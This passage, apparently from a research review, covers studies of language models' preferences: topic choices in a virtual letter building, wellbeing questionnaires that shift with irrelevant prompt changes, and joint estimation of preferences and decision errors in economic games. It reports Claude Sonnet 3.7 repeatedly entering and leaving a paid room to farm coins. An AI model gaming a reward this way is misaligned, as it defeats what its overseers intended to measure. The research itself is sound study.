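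The text written for the preferred outcome won in 51.2% of 8,400 pairs (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement, and wider gaps in utility made no difference. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

The judges could detect differences in quality. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its text won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. When winning would fund something harmful, the texts won 40.5% of the time against texts written with no sponsor. So the promised outcome can affect the writing, but the researchers chose the harmful causes themselves instead of using the models' own rankings, and safety training probably covers those causes.

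The experiment is good evidence against treating a fitted utility as a motive. It is less clear how far the result extends, because an appeal for effort is an instruction, while an imaginary sponsor's promise is a detail that a model can ignore. The confidence interval is also consistent with an effect of a few percentage points.

### Choosing which letters to read

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, by Tagliabue and Dung, tests whether a model's stated topic preferences match the topics it spends time on. They first asked three Claude models from 2025 what they would most like to talk about, 100 times for each of three wordings. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly named consciousness and understanding. Sonnet 3.7 mentioned AI and creativity more often, and its answers varied more with the wording.

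Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks, and one had criticism, some of it demeaning. After a tour, the model could enter rooms, read letters or wait. In a second condition, the model started with 200 coins, and entering the favourite room cost 20 while entering the room of criticism cost 2. In a third, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the room of criticism paid 20. The table shows the average share of letters read from the favourite room, over ten sessions per cell. Reading equally from all four rooms would give 25%.

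| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When the models could choose freely, their stated interests predicted behaviour in Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but not in Sonnet 3.7. The experiment gave less evidence of the expected dislike of criticism. With free choice, Opus 4 read about two critical letters per session, as many as coding letters, and often described the criticism as a source of insight.

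Payment disrupted the pattern more than cost did. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics than critical ones (3.6 against 3.3 per session), but Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 read more critical letters (4.6 against 2.5 and 5.8 against 2.3). The models earned coins for entering a room, whether or not they read anything. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the best-paid room, collecting about 1,150 coins per session. In one session, Opus 4 decided to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins" and almost entirely stopped visiting rooms.

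Tagliabue and Dung argue that a model still shows a strong preference for a room if it reads a quarter of the letters there when the room costs ten times as much as another. This assumes the coins mattered to the models, but nobody told the models what the coins were for, and they usually finished with more than half of them unspent. A model that entered a room could also keep reading there without paying again. The paid condition is more informative because it shows that, in some models, even a pointless reward can override a stated interest.

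### A questionnaire about wellbeing

Tagliabue and Dung also adapted the Ryff scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure wellbeing, with 42 statements about autonomy, purpose in life, self-acceptance and similar topics. The model rated its agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the ratings for half the statements, then added them all up, counting a higher total as greater wellbeing. They gave each statement to a fresh instance of the model and repeated the questionnaire 20 times in each condition.

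They then kept the statements the same but added something to the prompt that should not affect wellbeing: an instruction about formatting, a fictional dialogue to rate first, or a line telling the model to dislike cats. The table shows the average totals for the three Claude models and Hermes 3.

| Added to the prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
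| Reply in a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| End sentences with a maths symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Put a flower after every word | 199 | 175 | Too many refusals | 183 |
| Rate a dialogue first | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Dislike cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

Without additions, the totals from repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 4 to 9 points. Many shifts were much larger, up to 43 points for Sonnet 3.7 after the dialogue. Opus 4's score rose with every addition. The total therefore does not measure one stable state.

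Within each condition, however, the answers were consistent across items and repetitions. Tagliabue and Dung find this striking and suggest that the models may have several stable patterns of response and switch between them when the prompt changes slightly. But a model that answered every item with the neutral 4 would also pass their consistency check, and it would score 168, close to the scores of Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes 3 without additions. Some of the consistency may therefore come from cautious answers near the middle of the scale.

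### Preferences and mistakes

When a model's behaviour departs from an extracted preference, either the preference was extracted incorrectly or the model chose badly, and behaviour alone can't show which. A chooser who always takes the option with the highest utility acts exactly like one with the opposite utilities who always takes the lowest. This problem is separate from that of identifying a reward from probabilities, where many rewards fit even though the observer assumes that the policy is optimal.

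Less extreme cases come up in ordinary games. Suppose two players each receive 10 tokens in each of two rounds and can keep them or contribute them all to a common fund. Contributing returns 6 tokens to the contributor and gives 6 to the partner. The partner copies the player's previous move. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes in the first round, because losing 4 tokens then brings 6 in the second. A player who never looks ahead but values the partner's tokens as much as its own also contributes, because the partner gains more than the player loses. The two players make the same first move even though they differ in both their preferences and their ability to plan.

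To infer a preference, an investigator must therefore assume something about how the chooser makes mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, errors are random and become rarer as the gap in utility widens. Inferring how well a model chooses also requires an assumption about what it wants. More varied situations can reduce the ambiguity, as in the second round of the example, where the selfish player keeps its tokens and the generous one contributes.

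Beliefs cause a similar ambiguity. A model that recommends treating a patient may think the illness likely, or may consider a missed illness much worse than an unnecessary treatment. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask the model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then find the weights on each kind of error that best explain those decisions. If a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of illness above 20%, it behaves as if missing an illness were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. This inference assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it states.

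### Estimating both at once

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and decision errors together. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played three games with a partner who followed a rule stated in the prompt. In the first game, players contribute to a common fund, as in the example. In the second, they risk a loss if they contribute too little. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Their choices also help or harm the environment by a stated amount. Apart from a fixed scale, an outcome's utility is

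m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × (gap between the two) + e × environmental benefit

The numbers m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The number a is the share of concern for money that goes to the partner. A second set of numbers describes how the model chooses: how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how closely its choices follow its utilities, how strongly it favours repeating its last move, and how often it picks at random.

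For any combination of these numbers, the researchers can calculate the probability of every choice the model made. They give more weight to combinations that make the observed choices more probable, so the result is a range of plausible explanations instead of a single best one. To separate the explanations, they used 500 scenarios per game, with one to five rounds and different partners and stakes. They also had to choose starting assumptions, which favour a player who plans ahead and chooses well. A systematic mistake that resembles a preference could therefore still be mistaken for one, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique separation.

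They compared the results with preferences estimated from 15 tests in which the model made one-off choices, such as dividing money between itself and someone else. In those tests, all three models appeared to care about their partner's money as much as their own when they had no instructions about what to value. In the games, they showed almost no concern for the partner's money and less concern for the environment. Predictions from the one-off tests understated how much money the models would secure for themselves in the final round of every game. Poor planning can't explain the difference, because there is nothing left to plan for in a final round. A running score may encourage a model to maximise its own score, as the points in Mikaelson and colleagues' experiment may have done.

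The researchers then instructed the models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities. Estimates from the games correlated with the intended priorities at 0.87 to 0.92, and those from the one-off tests at 0.83, but individual estimates could be far off. For a persona told to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight should have been 1 in both games, but it was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Estimating both the preferences and the decision errors predicted new choices better than fixing the preferences at their intended values and estimating only the errors. It also predicted them better than estimating the preferences while assuming that the models chose almost perfectly.

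Preferences inferred from one game carried over to another better than preferences from the one-off tests did, especially for money and the environment. Abels and colleagues also used everything estimated in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. In most cases, this predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as assuming that the model acted optimally on its instructions. The exceptions were Qwen in the shared-resource game, and Muse in the common-fund game when predicted from the shared-resource game.

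Some of this success may have little to do with preferences. The transferred estimates included the decision errors, so a habit such as repeating the last move could improve predictions in both games. The prompts also gave the model the same priorities in each game, which may have made its behaviour more similar across games.
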